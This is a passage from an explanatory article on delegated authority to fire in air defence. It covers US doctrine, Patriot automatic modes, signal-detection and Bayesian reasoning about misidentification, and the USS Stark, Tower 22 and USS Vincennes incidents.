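# Delegated Authority to Fire and the Misidentification of Targets

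## What does it mean to delegate the authority to fire?

Delegated authority to fire is permission that a military commander gives in advance for a subordinate, a crew or a weapon to attack targets without asking each time. Armed forces rely on it because an attack can arrive before a request for permission can go up the chain of command and be answered. The drawback is that the subordinate, crew or weapon must identify the target, often from incomplete evidence. One possible mistake is a false engagement, or firing on something that was not a lawful or intended target. Soldiers call it friendly fire when the victim is on their own side. The opposite mistake is a missed threat, a real attacker that nobody fires on.

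Air defence has unusually explicit rules for delegating the authority to fire. The US rules are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a doctrine manual for all the services. A newer edition replaced it in April 2023, but the definitions have probably changed little. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists only one change to the definition of combat identification, which replaces "attaining" with "achieving".

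### One aircraft, from detection to launch

When a radar picks up an unexpected object, the system at first has only a detection, which is a radar return. A computer or an operator has to evaluate the detection before it becomes a track, the system's record of one object's position, course and assigned identity. The manual names no separate authority for this step, although every later step depends on the track corresponding to a real object.

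Next, someone must label the track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The power to do this is called identification authority. It starts with the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services in a theatre. This commander normally delegates it to an area air defence commander and allows further delegation to regional and sector commanders. The labelling usually happens at the tactical level, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the tactical commander must be able to do it in real time.

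An intermediate permission, commit authority, lets a headquarters send a fighter to intercept the object or tell a missile battery to track and target it. It does not permit anyone to shoot. That requires engagement authority, the power to decide whether to use weapons against a particular threat. This too begins with the joint force commander and normally passes to the area air defence commander, but depending on the target, it can pass down as far as a single firing unit. In the manual's example, short-range units may decide for themselves whether to fire on cruise missiles and drones, and surface-to-air missile units whether to fire on ballistic missiles, while the decision to fire on an enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher. This makes sense because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide and has no crew who might turn out to be friendly.

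The crew is at the bottom of the chain. In the Patriot, a US Army surface-to-air missile system that entered service in 1984, a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, an MIT course presentation, Bertuccelli (2004) roughly estimated that detection takes 20 seconds, verification and identification 10 to 60, and selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile 20. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, while one of the Iraqi missiles of the period had a flight time of three to four minutes. These are a student's estimates, not combat measurements. Still, identification is the only step he lists that can be shortened, so a hurried crew will spend less time on it.

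### How much identification a shooter needs

Commanders set the required standard by declaring a weapons control status for a given area and time. Under *weapons free*, units may fire on any target that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, the normal setting, they may fire only on targets identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or on an order from proper higher authority. Commanders can set different statuses at the same time for different weapons, for different blocks of airspace, and for ballistic missiles and aircraft.

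| Status | Track identified as friendly | Track of unknown identity | Track identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No fire | May fire | May fire |
| Tight | No fire | No fire | May fire |
| Hold | No fire | No fire | Fire only on a specific order |

(Self-defence is an exception throughout, and the rules of engagement apply on top.)

The problem lies in the middle column. Moving from weapons tight to weapons free allows a crew to fire at tracks it has not identified, though it knows no more about them than before. Read literally, the wording of weapons free would also allow fire at a track labelled neutral, such as an airliner, so the other rules in force have to protect the airliner.

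Separately from its status, a firing unit has a mode of control. Under centralised control, it must ask a higher echelon for permission to engage each track. The Joint Chiefs treat this as the normal mode for engaging aircraft because it minimises the chance of hitting a friendly one. Under decentralised control, the unit does not need permission for each engagement. The higher echelon monitors and steps in only by exception, for example to stop an attack on a friendly aircraft or to keep two batteries from firing at the same target. Autonomous operation, which here does not refer to robots, means that a unit has lost all communication with its headquarters and its commander takes full responsibility for firing under the rules, status and directives last in force.

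Identification authority and engagement authority are formally separate, but under a standing permission to fire, the first can trigger the second. A battery set to decentralised control and weapons tight may fire on hostile tracks without asking, so whoever labels a track "hostile" has in practice released the weapon. That person may sit in another building and may think of the task as bookkeeping.

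### Rules of engagement and the self-defence exception

Rules of engagement are a military's directives on when, where and against whom it may use force. The Department of Defense (2023) has released a partly redacted copy of the standing rules that the Joint Chiefs issued to US forces in 2005. These rules allow force on two different grounds.

One ground for firing is conduct that shows a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. Both definitions also include force, or the threat of it, meant to impede a US mission. Whether force is imminent depends on all the facts known to US forces at the time, and any level of command can make the determination. "Imminent" need not mean immediate or instantaneous, which leaves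 much to the judgement of the people present.

Under the standing rules, a unit commander who sees a hostile act or hostile intent always has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit. A ship or battery that believes itself under attack can therefore shoot even under weapons hold, when headquarters has withheld general permission to attack enemy aircraft. The right also covers other US forces nearby, but it does not automatically cover allies. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise the defence of foreign forces, and the U.S. Air Force cautions that self-defence may or may not extend to defending others, depending on the instructions in force. Where time allows, the unit should give a warning and a chance to withdraw, and the nature, duration and scope of its response should not exceed what is needed to counter the threat.

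The self-defence exception depends on identification as much as the general permission does, because a unit defends itself against what it believes is attacking it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked around the Patriot for more than 35 years, gives an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, he writes, the engagement was permissible self-defence because the system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. He also reports that after a second friendly aircraft was lost, the Air Force denied Patriot units any engagement authority, even in self-defence. It seems, then, that commanders can in practice suspend a right that the standing rules treat as inherent when they stop trusting the identifications behind it.

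The other ground for force is status. Once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, US forces may attack its members without first observing a hostile act or intent. The shooter's decision then depends on whether an aircraft belongs to the hostile force rather than on what it is doing.

### What each cue can establish

The Joint Chiefs distinguish positive identification, which rests on physical evidence about the object itself (its point of origin, a visual sighting, an electronic reply, or the signals it emits), from procedural identification, which rests on whether the object obeys the airspace rules. Soldiers also use "positive identification" more loosely, for the degree of certainty that the rules require before an attack. A commander chooses that degree. If a mass of cruise missiles might carry nuclear or chemical warheads, a commander may accept weaker identification, and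 more friendly fire, to keep any missile from getting through.

The best-known electronic cue is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A radar operator's equipment sends a coded radio challenge to a tracked aircraft, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends a coded reply. Western forces change the codes at set times. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the codes may be wrong, the transponder may have failed or the crew may have switched it off, and many small military drones don't carry one.

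Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026 in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly fire incident. All the crew members survived. The command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but press reports then pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Both types carry IFF. These early reports did not settle the cause, but the article notes that wrong codes or a malfunction could explain why the F-15Es did not register as friendly, and that neither would justify opening fire. Standard practice across Western militaries is to identify an aircraft visually when other means fail.

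Speed, course and altitude are reliable measurements, and they are almost enough to identify a ballistic missile, because its flight path is distinctive and fairly predictable. But they show only what an aircraft could be doing. For example, a jet flying fast and straight towards a base may be attacking it or returning to land.

Radar emissions can narrow down the type of equipment aboard an aircraft, and from that the type of aircraft. They cannot show what the pilot intends, or even who owns the aircraft if both sides or their allies have bought the same model.

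The main procedural cue is an aircraft's position relative to an air corridor. An aircraft that follows the rules counts as friendly, while one that breaks them may count as hostile if nobody has positively identified it. But a breach shows only that the pilot is not following the plan, perhaps because of damage or because nobody passed the plan on. The Joint Chiefs warn that misunderstanding the airspace plan raises the risk of friendly fire. An enemy can also pass as friendly by flying down a friendly corridor.

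People trust sight more than any other cue, and at close range it can reveal an aircraft's type and sometimes its markings. A missile crew shooting at long range cannot get that close. Knowing the type also doesn't establish nationality, since Kuwait, for example, flies the American F/A-18.

Doctrine also permits "formation assessment", in which an operator applies one aircraft's identity label to others flying in mutual support with it. The manual describes this as "guilt by association" and notes that it raises the risk of both attacking friends and protecting enemies.

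### A decision about one target, an order about a class

All these rules authorise a shot in one of two ways. In the first, a commander looks at one track and orders its destruction, as with the fire control order "engage" and each permission under centralised control. In the second, a commander describes a class of targets and permits fire on anything that fits. Weapons free, weapons tight under decentralised control, and the declaration of a hostile force are standing orders of this second type.

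An individual authorisation means that someone with the authority to refuse has considered the particular object, whereas under a standing order that person made the judgement before the object appeared. The crew then only has to decide whether a track meets the order's description. Even if the crew does this correctly, it can destroy something the commander would have spared, because the description was too broad or the identity on the screen was wrong. A human crew may still hold fire when a target meets the description but looks odd, though a standing order does not guarantee this.

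The Patriot air defense system is an example of delegating the authority to fire to a machine. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software evaluates every track to determine which are hostile and threatening, and in what sequence to engage them. In semi-automatic mode, the system launches only when an operator commands it to, while in automatic mode it carries out the engagement unless an operator overrides it. Bertuccelli calls these modes management by consent and management by exception. Identification is set to automatic or manual separately, so identification and firing can each run without a person.

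Automatic mode is a standing order in the full sense, because selecting it authorises the weapon to fire on any track that meets the software's criteria for hostile and threatening. The operator's override keeps this an individual decision only if the operator examines each track, has grounds to doubt the label and acts within the seconds available. Otherwise the weapon fires on the earlier permission alone, without a crew that might hesitate. Hawley describes the engagement algorithms as "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and complains that automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence the process.

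The launchers were one such point. After the Tornado was lost in 2003, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Then a false missile track appeared, and a battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. He meant for the units to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order released the first available launcher, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that readying the launchers would fire them or forgot in the heat of the moment.

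## Why does an order to engage a class of targets lead to wrong engagements?

Commanders give standing permission to fire mainly because a crew under attack may not have time to ask. The missile that first hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 was in the air for about two minutes. Radio links to headquarters can fail. Attackers can also arrive together, and a headquarters that needs 30 seconds per track would take ten minutes to judge a raid of twenty. An order that describes the targets in advance removes this delay. But any description will miss some attackers or fit some harmless tracks, and when attackers are rare, most of the tracks that fit even a good description can be harmless.

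### Two attacks that met no fire

The Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it. Thirty-seven of the crew died. The ship never fired a weapon, although the crew had permission to shoot. The rules of engagement, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in part with its formal investigation, gave the captain the right and responsibility to defend the ship and stated that US forces did not intend to absorb a first attack.

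The crew also had warning. The destroyer USS Coontz kept reporting that the jet was flying a "ship attack profile", and by about 20:45 the captain knew it was some 120 nautical miles away and heading towards him. At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles out, a radar operator asked the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence, for permission to radio a standard warning. The officer answered, "No, wait." At 21:05 the jet turned towards the ship, but nobody in the combat information centre noticed at first. The officer spotted the turn at about 21:07, around the time the jet launched its first missile. The operator sent two radio warnings at 21:08, a minute before the missile hit. The investigation found that the crew on watch had expected the jet to fly past and had organised themselves to collect data for the report they would have to file afterwards.

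The watch had some reason to expect this. The U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, counts 330 such Iraqi missions in the nine months before the attack. They had struck 40 ships but never an American warship, and Iraqi aircraft flew over US warships every day. Iraq was also close to being an ally, and commanders in the Gulf badly wanted to avoid shooting down one of its aircraft by mistake.

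The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, rejected the Navy's conclusion that poor leadership and an unready watch were to blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* describes a letter in which he admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but blamed the ship's radars and electronics. Faulty equipment might explain why nobody in the combat information centre saw the missiles on a screen, but not why the crew failed to react to the jet, which the ship's radar had tracked continuously since 21:01.

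On the Iraqi side, the same attack was a false engagement. The pilot's superiors told a joint US–Iraqi inquiry that he had relied on radar alone, in darkness, and learned only the next day that he had hit an American ship (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The inquiry did not interview the pilot. Iraq's government claimed that the Stark had been inside Iran's declared war zone, while the US Navy put it 20 nautical miles outside. Iraq's defence makes sense only if any ship in the zone counted as a target, which is a very broad class.

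Permission was a bigger problem at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders. A drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people there on 28 January 2024. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted anonymous officials who thought the base might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning at the same time. About a week later, the military's initial assessment was instead that the drone had probably flown too low to detect, according to Horton, Nakashima and Oakford in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*.

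The Army's full investigation does not fit either version well. A Washington Post account of it in Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the screen in the operations centre showed an unknown object approaching from the south four minutes before the explosion. The watch team and its surveillance camera were following the American drone as it landed, and nobody assessed the object as a threat. Members of the team told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. So the American drone probably mattered because it distracted the team, and there is little sign that anyone confused it with the unknown object.

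Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot the drone down, so more authority to fire would not have been enough to protect it. The base had only electronic systems meant to disable drones or push them off course, and four months earlier the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had denied its request for something better. The crew could still have told everyone to take cover. But an enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge of the night shift, and the investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", even when danger was imminent.

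### Moving the criterion

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions in which harmful and harmless things can look alike. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives a standard version. Applied to air defence, the theory assumes that an operator can sum up the evidence about a track in a single number, its apparent threat. The values for harmless tracks vary around a low average, and those for hostile tracks vary around a higher one. The two spreads overlap, so some values could come from either kind of track.

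The operator has to pick a cut-off, called the criterion, and treat every track above it as hostile. A hostile track below the criterion is a missed threat, and a harmless track above it leads to a false engagement. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the averages for hostile and harmless tracks are, in standard deviations. It depends on the sensors, the operator's skill and how closely attackers resemble everyone else. The operator, or whoever writes the operator's orders, can move the criterion at will.

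This example assumes a sensitivity of 2, an invented figure; a real one could come only from laboratory measurements. Harmless tracks average 0 and hostile tracks average 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With the criterion at 1.0, halfway between the averages, the operator misses 16% of the attackers and fires on 16% of the harmless tracks. If the criterion drops to 0.5, misses fall to 7% but false engagements rise to 31%. Changing the order from weapons tight to weapons free has much the same effect as lowering the criterion.

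Only better evidence reduces both wrong engagements and missed targets at once. At a sensitivity of 3, the average evidence for targets and the average for non-targets are three standard deviations apart, and a criterion halfway between them leads to engaging 7% of non-targets and missing 7% of targets. Tower 22 had too little of this evidence. Its radars did not classify incoming objects, and an airman who had served there in 2023 told The Intercept (2024) that one radar was broken 80 percent of the time.

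People also change the criterion informally. One of the Stark's consoles had an audible alarm for incoming missiles, but its operator had switched it off. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he said it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. Switching it off stopped the false alarms, but it also meant the sound could not alert him to a real missile.

### When most of the tracks that fit are harmless

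A false engagement rate of 16% is a share of the harmless tracks. A crew looking at a track that fits its orders needs a different number, the chance that this track is hostile, and that depends heavily on how common attackers are. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of tracks are hostile, and that the description in the standing order fits 95% of hostile tracks and 3% of harmless ones. Then:

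P(hostile, given that the track fits) = (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) = 0.39

Only 3% of harmless tracks fit the description, but 61% of the tracks that fit it are harmless, because there are 49 harmless tracks for every hostile one. The table gives the same calculation for 100,000 tracks and adds an independent second cue, present in 90% of hostile tracks and 10% of harmless ones.

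| | Hostile tracks | Harmless tracks | Chance that such a track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Fit the description | 1,900 | 2,940 | 39% |
| Fit the description and show the second cue | 1,710 | 294 | 85% |

Requiring the second cue cuts false engagements by 90% but nearly triples missed threats, from 100 to 290. The crew spares about 14 harmless tracks for each extra attacker it lets through.

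All this holds only if the second cue is independent of the first. Among harmless tracks, those that fit the description must be no more likely than the others to show the second cue, and the same must be true among hostile tracks. If the second cue only repeats the first, the chance stays at 39%, but a crew that mistook the repetition for independent evidence of the same strength would calculate 95%. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) gives the example of two intelligence reports that quote the same source. Its method relies on a human operator to notice the connection, which is hard for someone with a minute to decide.

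The Stark's watch dealt with both kinds of evidence that evening. The Coontz was in port and relaying the track from a radar aircraft, so its position reports could not confirm what that aircraft had reported. But when one of the Stark's own radars showed a ship that would pass close by, the crew looked for it with another radar and found that the contact was false.

The 2% in the example is the prior, the chance that a track is hostile before anyone considers the evidence. Someone has to choose it, and people have long argued about this part of Bayesian methods. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) calls the prior a guess and starts from 0.5, even odds that a target is present. Even odds may be a reasonable way to admit ignorance, but they would be a terrible guess for ordinary air traffic. In the example above, they would raise the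 calculated chance that the track is hostile from 39% to 97%.

Experience is a better basis for the prior, but it may still leave the prior uncertain. Even if all 330 Iraqi missions had passed within range of a US warship without attacking, the true rate of attack could still be nearly 1%. The "ship attack profile" was also weak evidence of an attack on an American ship, because the harmless flights followed it too. Three days before the Stark was hit, the Coontz met an approaching Mirage that never turned towards it. A standing order to shoot at any aircraft on that profile might have saved the Stark, but by then the US Navy would have shot down many Iraqi jets whose pilots meant it no harm.

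### The price of each mistake

How likely must an attack be before a crew should fire? Write p for the chance that the track is hostile, C_false for the cost of a false engagement and C_miss for the cost of a missed threat. If the crew fires, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds fire, the expected loss is p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice when the first quantity is smaller, which means when:

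p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the crew should fire only above 50%. If a missed threat is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10%, and if a false engagement is nine times worse, it rises to 90%. A track with a 39% chance of being hostile is therefore worth firing on if a miss costs more than about one and a half times as much as a false engagement. (The formula leaves out the cost of the missile and assumes that it hits.)

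We can also use the formula to find how much worse a missed threat must be than a false engagement to justify a given criterion. In the signal detection example, a track exactly at 1.0 is as typical of hostile tracks as of harmless ones, so its reading leaves the chance that it is hostile at the prior. If the prior is 2%, firing on that track makes sense only if a missed threat is at least 49 times as bad as a false engagement. At 0.5, the ratio must be at least about 133. A commander who lowers the criterion accepts such a ratio, even if no one has calculated it.

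Under a standing order, the commander has to weigh these harms in advance for every track that will fit the order, and the crew may apply the result without knowing the ratio behind it. According to *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), the response to a track identified as friendly, neutral or hostile is normally preprogrammed, and the risky decision comes with unknown tracks. But a "hostile" label with a 39% chance of being right looks the same on the screen as one with an 85% chance, and triggers the same response.

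The threshold also depends on what the crew proposes to do. A needless order to take cover makes people lose some sleep. If that is a thousandth as bad as failing to warn of a real attack, the alarm is justified whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.1%. Tower 22 had received an intelligence report about 90 minutes earlier that militias were openly discussing an attack on US forces in the area, so the chance that an unknown object heading for the base was an attack was probably well above 0.1%. A radio warning from the Stark would also have done almost no harm, and under the rules in force commanders were to take graduated action as a situation developed. The Coontz had done so with the Mirage it encountered. It radioed for identification at 39 miles, turned broadside so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed its decoys, all without firing. Standing permission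 for steps like these carries far less risk than standing permission to fire.

### The same small risk, many times over

Under a standing order, the risk of a mistake recurs at every encounter until somebody cancels the order, whereas a commander who approves one engagement runs that risk once. Suppose the chance of firing on a harmless aircraft is one in 100,000 per encounter and encounters are independent. This rate is invented, not the Patriot's actual one. Over 100,000 encounters, the chance of no mistake is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. After 300,000 encounters, it is about 95%.

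Mistakes in the field probably come in clusters, because a description that wrongly fits one aircraft will wrongly fit others in the same situation. For a given average rate, clustering makes a long run without mistakes more likely. It also makes such a run weaker evidence that the order is safe, since the situation that exposes the flaw may not have come up yet.

### Where the model fails

Signal detection theory assumes that an observer has looked at the evidence. At Tower 22 an object appeared on the screen and, as far as the investigators could tell, nobody compared it with any criterion. Lowering the threshold for action does not help if no one is examining the track. The Army responded by cutting the night shift from twelve hours to eight, assigning more leaders to the base and increasing training.

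The 85% figure also requires the cues to be independent, which they seldom are. Battle damage could knock out a friendly jet's IFF transponder and force the pilot to leave the assigned air corridor to get home. The missing reply and the breach of the corridor would then look like two reasons for suspicion, though they have the same cause. The true chance that the jet is hostile is lower than the multiplication gives, and a crew has no quick way to find out how much lower.

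The share of tracks that are hostile can change within minutes, while the order stays the same. If a raid begins and the share rises to 20%, the same description that was right 39% of the time becomes right 89% of the time. If the raid ends and the share drops to 0.2%, the description is right only 6% of the time, and firing on everything that fits makes sense only if a missed threat is at least about 16 times as bad as a false engagement. So an order that was sensible at the height of an attack can become reckless soon afterwards. Attackers can also change these odds. The militants may have timed their drone to reach Tower 22 as the American one was landing, which would have made it harder to pick out.

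Finally, people disagree about how bad each kind of error is, partly because the errors harm different people. A ship's crew can die if it misses a threat, while the passengers of a misidentified airliner have no say in the threshold for firing. Officers also have their careers to consider. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy had reprimanded the Stark's captain and its weapons officer, and that both were to leave the service. Any officer in the Gulf who read that had a new reason to fear holding fire too long. The U.S. Navy investigation also records that the rules of engagement were modified after the attack, although the chance that the next approaching aircraft was hostile had probably changed very little.

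## How did two warship crews come to fire on aircraft that were no threat?

On 3 July 1988, operating under rules the US Navy had modified after the attack on the Stark, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain believed the aircraft was a fighter coming to attack him. On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the crew of another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook returning US Navy jets for cruise missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed a second. Both ships carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Aegis measured the airliner correctly on the Vincennes, but the crew still acted on false beliefs about it. The crew on watch on the Gettysburg did not know that the equipment that should have identified the jets was failing.

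### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Most of the evidence about the airliner comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could use the ship's data tapes to compare the crew's recollections with the sensor measurements. The tapes did not record what the captain and his two senior officers had displayed on their consoles.

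The Vincennes had joined the US force in the region on 20 May and had never been in combat. Its crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport that its air force shared with the airlines, and intelligence reports warned of something unusual over the 4 July weekend.

By the time the airliner took off, the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian speedboats. The armed boats had been challenging merchant ships that morning, and at 9:45 local time one fired towards the cruiser's helicopter. The captain, Will Rogers, headed for the boats at high speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. When two of the boats turned towards the warships, he asked for and received permission to fire, and both ships opened fire at 10:13. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters. One of its two guns jammed, and the ship turned hard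 at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre.

At 10:17, Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's radar detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy". The US force in the Gulf had ordered its ships to give that label to every track that originated in Iran, regardless of how the aircraft behaved. The petty officer who supervised identification checked an airline timetable but evidently found no match for the late departure.

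At 10:18, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, were sharing the track over a data link. The Vincennes had numbered it 4474, and the Sides had numbered it 4131. The software matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later, a British warship joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's data. At 10:22, one operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds.

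Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131, but that doesn't exclude confusion over the airliner's old number. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445, although the tapes show about 385. The similar speeds may be a coincidence. The same message gave an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed only as it fell, and the reported speed could also have come from the fall.

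**At 10:19** the crew began to send radio warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. The force had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The warnings on the international frequency addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot could easily miss that they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency, because he was climbing and had two air traffic control centres to talk to.

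At 10:20, the identification supervisor reported the airliner as an F-14. The airliner's transponder was replying in Mode III, an IFF mode that civil and military aircraft both use, and the ship's main system recorded nothing else. But the supervisor had seen a reply on a separate readout in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. That readout accepted replies only from a set distance, and an operator had to move this "range gate" by hand to follow a target. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, then left the gate over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, whose signal carried unusually far because of the weather.

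At 10:21, Rogers's senior air defence officer told the task force commander, who was aboard a ship in Bahrain, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the Vincennes would fire at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The rules allowed Rogers to fire in self-defence without asking. Headquarters had no time to verify the identification and was relying on the Vincennes for it, so the request added no real check. At about the same time, an officer in the combat information centre jumped up and told Rogers that the track was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

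At 10:22, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held his fire because the ship had picked up no radar signals from the supposed fighter. The order went out to point a fire control radar at it. A fighter pilot would normally notice this, but airliners do not normally carry the equipment to detect it.

At 10:23, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported over the internal voice network that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. It was gaining speed, as airliners do after take-off, but it was above 11,000 feet and still climbing.

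At 10:24:05, Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor and 8 nautical miles from the ship.

The false account persisted after the airliner was shot down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the ship reported that it had destroyed an F-14, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said publicly that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor.

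### Scenario fulfilment and its rivals

The coordinator was a trained operator, yet he reported a descent when his console showed a climb. Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a particular event interpret the evidence to fit it and may even misperceive what is in front of them. On this account, the coordinator became sure that he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted the data to match.

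The coordinator's actions after the F-14 report support this. He challenged the aircraft's transponder again and got only the Mode III reply. That reply was consistent with a fighter, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, but it did not confirm one. He continued to tell other ships that the track was an F-14.

Other facts fit a psychological explanation less well. The Mode II reply that began the misidentification was a real signal that the supervisor attached to the wrong aircraft, and the position of the range gate is enough to explain that mistake. Several crew members also misremembered the airliner's Mode III code, but this error did not make it look more hostile. Some recalled that the airliner was at 7,800 feet when the ship fired. That was its altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, so they may have been remembering its fall as an attack.

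Even the timing of the false reports is uncertain. The investigation placed the first one 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, but the coordinator remembered no change in altitude until the aircraft was 11 nautical miles away. According to the tapes, it was at 12 miles when the final minute began and at 10 miles 19 seconds later, so it must have passed 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered correctly, his reports came too late to matter, though Rogers counted them among his reasons for firing. Fogarty also suggested another explanation, that the coordinator called out only ranges, which were falling, and his listeners took them for altitudes. Scenario fulfilment is plausible, but the medical team proposed it after the hearings had closed, and the evidence does not establish it.

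Stress is the most obvious rival explanation. The Vincennes crew were dealing with a gun battle, a jammed gun and a heeling ship, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The crew of the Sides offer a partial comparison, because they tracked the same aircraft without being in the gunfight. They heard the Vincennes crew call it an F-14, yet two operators judged it to be a regular Iran Air flight and remembered telling their superior, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of the absence of radar signals and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Rogers could have weighed both of those reasons as well, but the aircraft was flying almost straight at the Vincennes, whereas it was going to pass well clear of the Sides. Stress can explain why people made mistakes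 and did not check them, but not why the important mistakes all pointed towards an attack.

The design of the displays contributed more to the mistake than the official verdict suggests. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that the inquiry blamed the operators and not Aegis, and Fogarty did conclude that the system had functioned as designed. But the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive numbers on a small console display, and Rogers normally left that to others. Crowe recommended showing altitude trends on the large screens. An upward arrow there would have shown every senior officer that the aircraft was climbing, contrary to what the coordinator was reporting. It would not have corrected the Mode II error, which began at another awkwardly designed readout.

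Rogers removed another safeguard when he changed the seating plan. Before reaching the Gulf, he had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him and given that officer the radio link to headquarters. A less experienced officer took over the usual air defence coordinator's console. At the end, this officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, while a missile operator asked more than 20 times for a guidance radar and got no authorisation. The coordinator who reported the descent thought the new man was weak and began filling in for him. A 1992 thesis, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, explains the error by organisation and context of this kind instead of stress.

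According to Military Wiki's *Iran Air Flight 655*, a weak source, "some analysts" have charged that Rogers was too aggressive. The official record gives this some support. He took his ship towards the boats at high speed, and headquarters asked him to verify that they were not leaving before it let him fire. If he had stayed away, the airliner would not have flown towards a cruiser in the middle of a battle. But he also let the aircraft come well inside the 20 miles at which he had said he would shoot, against his air defence officer's request. Aggressiveness may explain how the Vincennes got into the fight, but it doesn't explain the F-14 label or the reported descent.

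### Would correct reports have saved the airliner?

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought neither the false IFF reading nor the false altitude was likely to have been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

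Crowe relied on what he called fundamentals. The ship was fighting Iranian boats. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship, gave off no telltale signals and did not answer. There was very little time, and nothing had ruled out a connection between the aircraft and the boats.

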